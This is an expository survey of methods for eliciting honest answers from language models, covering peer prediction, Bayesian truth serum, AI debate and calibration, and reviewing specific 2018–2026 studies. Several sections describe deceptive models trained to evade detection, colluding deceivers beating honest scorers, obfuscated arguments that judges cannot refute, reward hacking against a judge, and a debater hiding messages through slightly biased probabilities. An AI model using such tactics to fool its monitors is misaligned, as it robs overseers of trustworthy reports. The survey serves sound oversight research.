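Rewarding people for matching the majority gives anyone who disagrees a reason to hide it. Long before language models existed, economists addressed this problem with *peer prediction*, a way to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check. It pays each person for how well their answer predicts other people's answers, rather than for matching them, so an honest minority answer can earn more than a popular one.

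### Paying for an honest review

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) starts with the example of online reviews. Someone who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one. If the website paid reviewers for agreeing with each other, this person would do best to report a good experience.

Their alternative requires a website with accurate figures for how often good and bad products get good reviews. The website uses each review to calculate the probability that another reviewer will report a good experience. It then pays the first reviewer according to how well this probability predicted the other reviewer's report. The payment follows a proper scoring rule, which pays the most on average when the probability matches the reviewer's own belief.

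In the worked example, half of all products are high quality. A high-quality product gives 85% of buyers a good experience, and a low-quality one gives 45% of buyers a good experience. After one buyer has a bad experience, the chance that the next buyer has a good one is still 54%. A reviewer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the website gave to the other reviewer's report.

| Report after a bad experience | Website's probability of "good" next | Website's probability of "bad" next | Average score |
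|---|---|---|---|
| "Bad" (honest) | 54% | 46% | −0.69 |
| "Good" | 71% | 29% | −0.75 |

Reporting "good" is more likely to match the next review, but reporting "bad" scores higher because it leads the website to the right probabilities for that review. This depends on the other reviewer being honest too.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, works without a website that knows these figures. As Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, describe it, each person gives an answer and also predicts how everyone will answer. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The rest rewards answers that are more common than people predicted:

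$$I_k = \log \frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted. Suppose that 60% of people say bats are blind and expect most others to agree, while the 40% who know better also know that the myth is common:

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted by those who say "yes" | Predicted by those who say "no" | Geometric mean | $I_k$ |
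|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 60% | 80% | 60% | 71% | −0.17 |
| "No" | 40% | 20% | 40% | 26% | +0.42 |

The true answer wins with a minority of the votes because the people who know it can predict the common mistake, while the people who make that mistake don't expect others to disagree. Mytsyk and colleagues cite work by Goel in which surprisingly likely answers were also more truthful on TruthfulQA. But false answers can be surprisingly common too. If 5% of people think that NASA faked the Moon landings and people predict on average that 2% do, "faked" scores $\log(5/2) = 0.92$ and "real" scores −0.03.

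### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to score whole written answers from language models, including the reasoning. The *source* is the model whose answer gets the score. The *target* is another model that answered the same question. The *expert*, which can be much smaller than either, predicts the target's answer. If $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the two answers and $j$ is the expert, the source scores

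$$\log P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P_j(A_t)$$

The source's score is the gain in the expert's log-probability for the target's answer when the expert sees the source's answer first. If the probability rises from 20% to 50%, the source scores $\log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92$. If it falls to 10% instead, the source scores −0.69. Each participant's final score combines its scores across all targets and experts.

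To get the probabilities, the researchers tell the expert that Alice and Bob are students who answer questions separately. The prompt shows three earlier questions with both students' answers, then a new question with Alice's answer. The researchers measure the probability the expert assigns to Bob's exact answer, then repeat this with Alice's answers removed.

ICM's mutual predictability has no equivalent of the second term, so labelling everything "True" scores well. Under peer prediction, an expert that already expects "True" predicts no better after seeing another one. In principle, the peer-prediction score also favours knowledge over imitation. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, while someone who fails can't reconstruct the right solution.

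### Two theorems about honesty

In the theorems, each participant has a private answer $A_i^*$, which it reports if it is honest. The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts assign the same probability to each combination of private answers (a shared *prior*). Then honesty by everyone is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to score higher by changing only its own strategy. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

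The proof uses mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much knowing $X$ tells one about $Y$ on average. When everyone is honest, the source's expected score with a given target is $I(A_s^*; A_t^*)$. If the source instead changes its answers by some rule $\sigma$, the changed answers can't carry more information than the originals did:

$$I(\sigma(A_s^*); A_t^*) \le I(A_s^*; A_t^*)$$

The "equal to" part of that sign matters. Suppose two participants answer yes-no questions. Each privately favours "yes" half the time, and their private answers match 80% of the time.

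| What the participants report | Source's expected score |
|---|---|
| Both report their private answers | 0.19 |
| The source reports the opposite, the target is honest | −0.64 |
| Both report the opposite | 0.19 |
| Both always report "yes" | 0 |

Reporting the opposite keeps all the information, so two consistent liars score the same as two honest participants. If only one of the liars switched to telling the truth, its score would fall to −0.64. The theorem therefore shows that honesty is stable once established, but not that training will lead to it.

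Mytsyk and colleagues, whose method has the same weakness, reply that a model trained to follow instructions starts out close to honest. Any mixture of honest and inverted answers loses information and scores lower, so training would have to lower the score before it could reach consistent lying. This is a good reply for a model that starts out mostly honest, but a model that starts out deceptive would also have to pass through lower scores to become honest.

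The shared prior is unrealistic, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, because models learn from different data. Their second theorem lets priors differ as long as participants and experts are independent draws from the same population. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium if the numbers of experts $m$ and participants $n$ are both large enough:

$$\min(m, n) \ge 16\,c\,\log\left(c + |\mathcal{A}|/\delta\right), \qquad c = (I_0 + L_0)/\epsilon$$

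Here $\epsilon$ is the most anyone could gain by lying, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers. $I_0$ limits how strongly one participant's answer can be linked to another's, and $L_0$ limits how far priors can differ. If both limits are 1, probabilities can differ by a factor of about 2.7, and a four-option question with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ needs about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts.

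The main training experiment used four participants and one expert. The theorem gives a group size that is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller groups may still work. But a very small expert and much larger participants are harder to regard as draws from one population.

### Small experts and large deceivers

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was SmolLM, which has 135 million parameters. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than asking a model to judge the answers directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

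The task was easier because three of the four participants were honest, so the score mostly had to identify the one that differed from the others. The same training had little effect on a Llama model that had not learned to deceive, so it seems to have restored abilities the deceptive model already had.

Qiu and colleagues also tested how well the two methods could tell honest answers from deceptive ones. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked even when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it generally got better as the expert became weaker relative to them. The researchers explain this by analogy with a trial. A juror as capable as the defendant can work out most of the case alone, so an informant's testimony adds little. A weaker juror has to rely on the informant, so an honest informant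 helps more and a dishonest one does more damage.

The trend is less regular in the comparison of individual models, which measured how often a model's honest answer outscored its deceptive one (50% is chance).

| Expert | Participants | Honest answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | Qwen2.5-3B | 80.4% |
| SmolLM-360M | SmolLM-360M | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.6% |

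The best result of all came from an expert almost five times larger than the participants, so relative size can't be the whole explanation.

To test whether the score just measures similarity to an honest majority, the researchers used equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three families. Weaker experts again did better. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human ratings. But in groups of four Llama participants with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceivers got the higher scores once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest participants still scored higher at two against two, and results were mixed with three deceivers. The theorems don't cover collusion, and copies of one model could give the same false answer without communicating.

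### Sincere and mistaken

In these theorems, a participant is "honest" if it reports its private answer ($A_i = A_i^*$), even if that answer is false. Suppose that the target believes bats are blind, and that the expert gives this answer a probability of 60% beforehand, 90% after a source says "yes", and 20% after a source says "no". A source that shares the misconception and says "yes" scores $\log(0.9/0.6) = 0.41$, while one that correctly says "no" scores $\log(0.2/0.6) = -1.10$. Both scores depend only on the expert's probabilities for the target's answer, not on whether bats are actually blind.

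Results on correctness are accordingly much weaker than those on deception. With a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With larger experts it was negative, at −0.04 for 3 billion parameters and −0.16 for 7 billion. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, though this does not explain the negative ones. They also note that averaging by subject raises the overall figure to 0.50, but the averages vary greatly, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Common misconceptions such as the one about bats mostly concern general knowledge, but Qiu and colleagues did not test whether misconceptions caused the negative figure.

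Even sincere answers are harder to elicit when a participant knows what others will say. Miller and colleagues discuss "Yes Men", employees who have their own view of a plan but also some idea of what the boss thinks. No scoring function can elicit such an employee's own view alone, because the boss's likely opinion also helps to predict the boss's report. Language models are in a similar position, since they learn the facts about bats and the popularity of the myth from the same texts. A source could score well by giving the myth if it predicts that the target will too.

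Mytsyk and colleagues' own experiment comes close to separating sincerity from truth. They used the Bayesian truth serum to train models against sycophancy. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, saw true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion. It gave 64 responses to each question, each containing an answer and a prediction of how people would answer, and the reward depended only on comparing these responses. Adding the user's opinion changed 23% of the model's answers before training and 4% afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Without the opinion, accuracy fell by 2 points, which is within the noise, so training made the model stick to its answers more without improving its underlying accuracy. Mytsyk and colleagues say that their theory concerns the model's own belief and not the correct answer.

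A group that is unanimous and predicts its own unanimity scores zero, so this reward, unlike majority rewards, does not keep rewarding a model for answering "0" to everything. Two training runs still ended with the model giving a single answer to every question. An answer that is becoming more common earns a reward until the model's predictions match its new frequency. The effect on the true-or-false questions was small for three of the five models tested.

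It is also unclear how much the honesty theorems explain. A variant of the truth serum with a stronger guarantee for small groups didn't significantly reduce sycophancy, while another method with a weaker guarantee worked about as well as the original. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the benefit comes from giving rarer answers larger rewards.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies peer prediction to the judges of an answer. One model generates answers and several others label them correct or incorrect. For each pair of judges, a two-by-two matrix $M$ counts how often each combination of labels occurs in a batch of answers. The reward is $\det(M_1) \cdot \det(M_2)$, where the two matrices come from separate batches. Suppose that in each batch, two judges both label four answers correct and four incorrect, and disagree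 on two, once in each direction. Each determinant is $4 \times 4 - 1 \times 1 = 15$, so the reward is 225. A judge that labels every answer "correct" gets zero, which removes the easiest way to collude. But a judge that reverses all its labels gets $(-15) \times (-15) = 225$, the same as an honest one. Chen and colleagues limit this risk by keeping each judge close to its starting behaviour, which they assume is roughly truthful.

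They report accuracy more than 10% higher than with existing methods, on benchmarks including MMLU and GPQA. The judges' reward gives each one an incentive to report its own judgment, but a majority vote among them still decides which answers count as correct. If three of five judges honestly report that bats are blind, the generator is rewarded for agreeing with them.

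## Debate: accepting the answer that survives argument

If one model knows that bats can see and the others don't, debate lets it explain why they are wrong, which voting and peer prediction do not. Two models argue about a question in front of a judge, either a person or a weaker model, who picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models this way for questions that people can't judge unaided.

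### The game

Both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. During training, the debaters learn from what wins, as Go programs do when they play against themselves. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer without running a debate.

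Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one of them resigns because they no longer expect to change the judge's mind.

The full case for an answer is a tree of every possible point and every reply to it, which is far too large to read. A debate follows one path through this tree. If both debaters are good, that path is evidence about the rest of the tree, because a debater with a stronger objection would have used it. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate any of the moves in a professional Go game can still see who won.

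The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater who says that bats are blind has to keep the story consistent under questioning, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. If lying is harder in this way, the best strategy is to be honest. But a false statement can be short and familiar while its refutation is long, and the judge may already believe the false statement. Irving and colleagues list this among their reasons to worry, and they think the claim should be tested in each setting.

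### Counting primes with a judge who checks one number

The theory behind debate is easiest to see in one of their mathematical examples, scaled down here. Alice and Bob debate how many of the numbers from 0 to 15 are prime. The correct answer is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says 7. The rules require her to say how many are in each half of the range. Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong, and she has to split that half in the same way.

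| Range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge works out that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. Hiding the extra prime elsewhere wouldn't have helped her, because when a wrong total is split into two counts that add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob can follow the error down to a single number. If she had said 6, she could have made every split correct, and Bob would have had nothing to challenge. The judge only has to check four additions and one number. For a range of about a billion numbers, the debate would take 30 rounds.

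The general result uses a judge $H$ that is a fast computer program, meaning that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the question $q$ (like $n^2$ or $n^3$, not $2^n$). Alice can win if

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies at each turn, she can respond in a way that leads the judge to rule for her.

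Without debaters, such a judge can answer only the questions it can solve quickly, the class P. If one model gives it an answer to check, like a completed sudoku, it can handle the class NP. A debate whose length grows polynomially with the question extends this to PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof uses a textbook theorem that any PSPACE problem can be written in the form above. Alice makes the "there exists" choices and Bob the "for all" ones, so Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is yes.

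This is a lot of power for a weak judge, but it assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computation and that the judge never gets a small step wrong. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real models to achieve it.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computation, which mattered when people tried the game. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this an *obfuscated argument*.

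Suppose Alice defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Bob knows the answer is false, so he knows the argument contains a mistake, but he doesn't know where. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The judge can't easily distinguish this debate from one in which Alice's argument is sound and a dishonest Bob insists that it must contain an error.

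Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments. The debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong, then repeats this step for that claim. Eventually, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support anything. Bob avoids this problem in the prime-counting game only because he can always work out which half is wrong.

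They also point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Some of the experts' knowledge comes from having seen many examples. Language models have a great deal of this kind of knowledge, but debate is best at verifying knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning.

There have been two main theoretical answers. In the first, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), one debater writes out the whole argument, the other points to a single step, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument takes $T$ steps, an honest debater needs computation of order $T \log T$, which is not much more than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation. In the basic version, the number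 of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The method requires the full argument to be written in a form that people could check from start to finish if they had the time.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, bring back the splitting of claims but change Bob's job:

1. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into smaller ones.
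2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives each of these a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked until a person can judge what remains.

Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If neither he nor Alice knows where it is, he can give low probabilities, and she can't reliably show that any particular probability is wrong. An honest estimator therefore wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computation. An honest prover can also always win if she has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities.

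Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 independent claims are all true. If each claim is certain, so is the conclusion. If Bob gives each claim a probability of 99%, the conclusion's probability drops to $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$, so the argument is unstable. The probability would hardly change if the conclusion needed only most of the claims to be true. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which is a sensible way to err if the aim is safety, but some true answers have no stable argument that a prover can find. Stability is also hard to define correctly. A mistake in the definition in an earlier version of the paper caused an error in the main theorem, which three of the authors later found and corrected.

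### One judge in place of the end of inquiry

Debate is closer to Peirce's idea of truth as the opinion on which inquiry would finally settle than to coherence optimisation, although some researchers class it as the latter. A debate is meant to end when further argument would not change the judge's mind, and Irving and colleagues say that the method isn't working if the judge is still changing sides at the last statement. In theory, with perfect play, the debater whom the whole tree of arguments supports wins. The method uses one judge's verdict after a few rounds as a substitute for the opinion that everyone who investigated the question would eventually reach.

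Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) come close to stating this as a theorem. They describe their result as showing that, given two competing models, a judge can use a constant amount of human judgement to verify whatever "extremely extensive human reflection" could verify. If the result carried over to people and real models, debate would make Peirce's definition usable in practice.

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) explicitly idealise the person answering. They ask what someone would answer after all their biases had been pointed out, with access to all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call the result *reflective equilibrium*, and debate is a way to approximate it. Irving and Askell are explaining what it means for an AI system to do what people want, not offering a theory of truth. As a theory of truth it would be circular,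 because a person with all the knowledge in the world already knows that bats can see, and that counts as knowledge only because it is true.

Irving and Askell also expect people and cultures to go on disagreeing about what is good or bad even after such reflection, whereas Peirce's final opinion is one that all investigators share. If two judges would settle on different answers, debate gives a different "right" answer for each judge and has no way to choose between the two. This is acceptable for questions about holidays and perhaps for some moral questions, but not for factual questions like the one about bats.

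A real judge may also fall far short of the idealised one. Irving and Askell suggest, as an intuition, that debate brings a judge closer to the truth only if the judge is above some threshold. It will lead a biased judge towards the truth if they are willing to change their mind when someone exposes the bias, but further from it if they enjoy having the bias confirmed. In one of their informal trials, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge picked the lying debater because of a misunderstanding about the question, which the honest debater didn't know about and so never corrected.

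Barnes and Christiano had their judges decide which answer was better instead of which was true, because some statements, such as "The King of France is bald", are hard to call true or false. This makes the judge's task clearer, and it also moves the game from Peirce's theory of truth towards James's, since a "better" answer could be one that is more helpful to believe.

### When the judge can look

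Peirce's inquiry includes experiments, but two language models arguing from memory can't run any. A verdict based on their arguments alone therefore fails the changed-fact question.

Irving and colleagues recognise the problem and give the example of a coin toss that both debaters have seen and the judge hasn't. A debate about how the coin landed is useless if the judge never sees it. Irving and Askell therefore require that the judge in experiments be able to check some facts.

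In many versions of debate, the judge can check facts outside the arguments, and the pragmatist reading fits these versions less well. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe two models arguing about whether a large piece of software works. The dispute narrows to one function, then to a library it uses, and finally to which version of that library is installed on the company's system. The judge can quickly look this up. The arguments helped the judge find what to check, but a fact about the system decides the debate. This debate therefore passes the changed-fact question, because the verdict could have been different if someone had installed a different version.

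The only experiment in the 2018 paper works like this too. Two programs could see an image of a handwritten digit, but the judge, a small neural network, could not. One program argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about them, so every move gave the judge a small piece of evidence about the image. The result shows that competition can be a good way to select evidence, but not that argument would have worked without evidence.

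The theory does not distinguish between facts and opinions. In the 2023 paper, the judge consults an "oracle", which can be human judgement, search results, a camera or a sensor. In one example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study on the grounds that it has a clear methodological flaw. It estimates that 75% of people would agree about the flaw. If the other model objects, human raters look at the study, and the first model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. Whether the study is flawed affects the result only through the raters' judgement. Debate therefore comes closer to correspondence when the oracle is a camera than when it is a poll of raters.

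If a debater supports the claim that bats can see with a quotation from a zoology textbook, and the judge can check the quotation, the judge has evidence from outside the two models. But that evidence is still text, and its reliability depends on the zoologists' observations.

### People and models as judges

Early debate experiments with language models mostly gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models argue about a story that only the debaters could read, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested weak judges on mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full. On these, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests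 that some of the early gains came from the debaters finding passages in the hidden text, not from better judgement.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can change the mind of a judge who starts out wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither with special access to the answer, each argued for one of the statements over three rounds. Each judge chose a statement before and after reading the debate. About half of the judges started with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

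The study used 507 people across five experiments. These are the results for individual judges:

| What people read | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate about the statement | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate about a related statement | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| One adviser arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the gain in the top row was statistically significant. In the bottom row, people could question the adviser, who had to defend the false statement in half of the sessions. That made no significant difference to their accuracy.

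The result is encouraging, but the effect is modest. After a debate, 42% of judges were still wrong about a question with two options. The debate group, which had about 92 people judging from the percentages, happened to start ten points lower than the single-adviser group and so had more room to improve. The two groups' final accuracies differed by only nine points, which could easily happen by chance with groups of this size.

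More confident people were somewhat more likely to be right. In a pool that included people from the group experiments, 61% were right after a debate, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. When small groups of readers voted, their accuracy rose from 43% to 63%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

For model judges with no beliefs added to their prompts, the results were mixed:

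| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were significant, and the other changes were not. Most of these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy than it had with people who were close to guessing. The contrast in the paper's title is therefore a little unfair to the models. But Gemma's fall to chance level is hard to dismiss, because it could apparently answer many of the questions correctly until it read an argument for the other side.

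To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues also told model judges to hold a true or a false general belief, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro by ten points and that of GPT-4o by seven, with no significant change for the other three leading models. Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whatever belief it had been given, and its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% when that belief was false. This looks like debate amplifying a judge's existing beliefs, as Irving and Askell feared, though the model may just have been following its instructions.

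### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues used programming problems and visual logic puzzles to investigate why debate helps some model judges and not others. One model proposes a solution and argues for it, and a critic gives its own view, whether or not it agrees. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. They again compared debate with a single adviser, but this time the adviser defended its own answer rather than an assigned one.

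They scored the judge by *macro-F1*, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

| Task | Debater and critic | Judge | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
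| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The gains on three of the five pairings were significant, and the changes on the other two were not. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The two conditions also held or failed together in every pairing, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough.

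These conditions make sense because a critic that knows no more than the judge has nothing to add, and a judge that only reports a disagreement between two witnesses gains little. When the critic helped, it gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program would fail. The main effect was that judges approved fewer wrong solutions.

Letting the debaters reply to each other made no measurable difference. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Later rounds should matter if debate is an inquiry that gradually settles on the truth, so this result doesn't fit that view well. On these tasks, debate looks more like getting a second opinion and then checking it. But the experiment tested only finished models, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether replies are useful in training.

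### Training with debate

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate for its original purpose, training a model. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether its answers were correct. In the baseline, the judge's verdict was the reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge ruled against the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a third version that rewarded correct answers directly.

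| Reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. More importantly, with debate, accuracy held up after its peak and the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were correct. Staying near the peak is valuable because training on majority votes can also collapse after a good start.

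Some of this stability may simply be due to slower training, which could have delayed the decline. Debate training used a learning rate a quarter as large, and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Kenton and colleagues also say they don't fully understand why debate keeps the judge reliable.

An extra round, in which the solver replied to the critique, helped only when the judge was weak. It brought no advantage with the ordinary judge, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found with finished models. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited it to fewer than 50 words, a critique made it more reliable, and adding a reply improved it further. A judge that can't work out the problem has to depend on what the debaters tell it.

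Some runs began with instructions to give wrong answers. Training largely overrode these, and accuracy recovered to about the same peak as in runs without them. The rewards also overrode good instructions, as when a critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them because it was rewarded when the solver lost.

Models trained against a judge can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of giving correct answers. Kenton and colleagues expect the same to happen in debate unless the rules restrict the debaters, as their own word limit on critiques did.

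Another experiment bears on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The researchers used the correct answers to reward a critic for persuading the judge of the true verdict, whichever it was. The critic improved slowly, but when they trained it only to classify solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. The model could therefore recognise the truth but had trouble persuading the judge of it.

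Mathematics also suits debate because a judge can check a step for itself. Kenton and colleagues say that a persuasive but mistaken argument may be much harder to detect in subjects where the judge can't do this.

### Sincere debaters and questions of opinion

In most experiments, "lying" means defending the answer that the dataset marks as wrong. But Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that a liar has to believe the claim is false. A debater that sincerely thinks bats are blind isn't lying when it says so, and might argue just as well as one that knows they can see.

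To study belief separately from correctness, they used moral dilemmas and contentious questions of opinion. They asked four models each question five times, then again in different words, and kept the 145 of 300 questions on which every model gave a stable answer. They treated each model's stable answer as its belief.

Before some of the debates, models could choose their side after reading a description of a judge who would disagree with their belief, and they tended to choose the judge's side. They were more persuasive in the debates when they defended what they believed, yet another model rated their arguments against their own beliefs as better, especially for clarity and relevance. When the debaters spoke in turn instead of at the same time, the second speaker had a considerable advantage unrelated to truth or belief.

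The 2025 study presents the advantage of sincere debaters as support for the claim that lying is harder. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have favoured the side it already agreed with, since it probably learned from much the same kind of text as the debaters and may have shared many of their opinions. Even if sincerity does help, it would also help a debater who is sincerely mistaken, as in peer prediction.

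### What a correct verdict leaves open

A debate can also reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, note that a debater can usually win in many ways, by choosing which true things to say, in what order and with what emphasis. Suppose two debaters argue about whether bats are blind, and the one who correctly says "no" draws every example from studies of bats that carry diseases. The judge learns that bats can see, but may also come away with an exaggerated fear of them.

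Holland and colleagues describe this as a second goal that the debater pursues alongside winning. If $\Phi$ measures success in the debate and $\Psi$ measures success at the hidden goal, the debater picks a strategy $\sigma$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi(\sigma) + \lambda \Psi(\sigma)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Phi(\sigma)] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\lambda$ is how much the hidden goal matters to the debater, and $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable rate of success in the debate.

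They apply this to the 2023 protocol, in which a debater states a probability at each step and the judge accepts anything close enough to the right value. If the right value is 75% and the judge tolerates an error of five points (an invented figure), the debater can say 73% or 77% without losing. One such choice reveals very little, but if the debater leans slightly the same way in every round, the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for errors that lean the same way over several rounds. This leaves less room for a hidden message but makes more work for the judge. It also applies only to messages sent through stated probabilities, so it would not stop a debater from choosing only examples of diseased bats.

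## Calibration: scoring confidence against outcomes

In some versions of debate, the judge can settle a dispute by looking something up. Calibration always depends on facts of this kind, because it compares how confident someone was with what turned out to be the case. A forecaster is *calibrated* if the things they call 60% likely happen 60% of the time, and the same goes for every other probability they use. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write this condition for a language model as

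$$\Pr(c = 1 \mid p_i = p) = p$$

where $p_i$ is the model's stated confidence in answer $i$, and $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

One question can't show whether a model is calibrated. If it gives "Bats are blind" a probability of 60%, it has got bats wrong, but 60% of the statements to which it gives that number may still be true. Researchers therefore sort answers into groups $B_m$ by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

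$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

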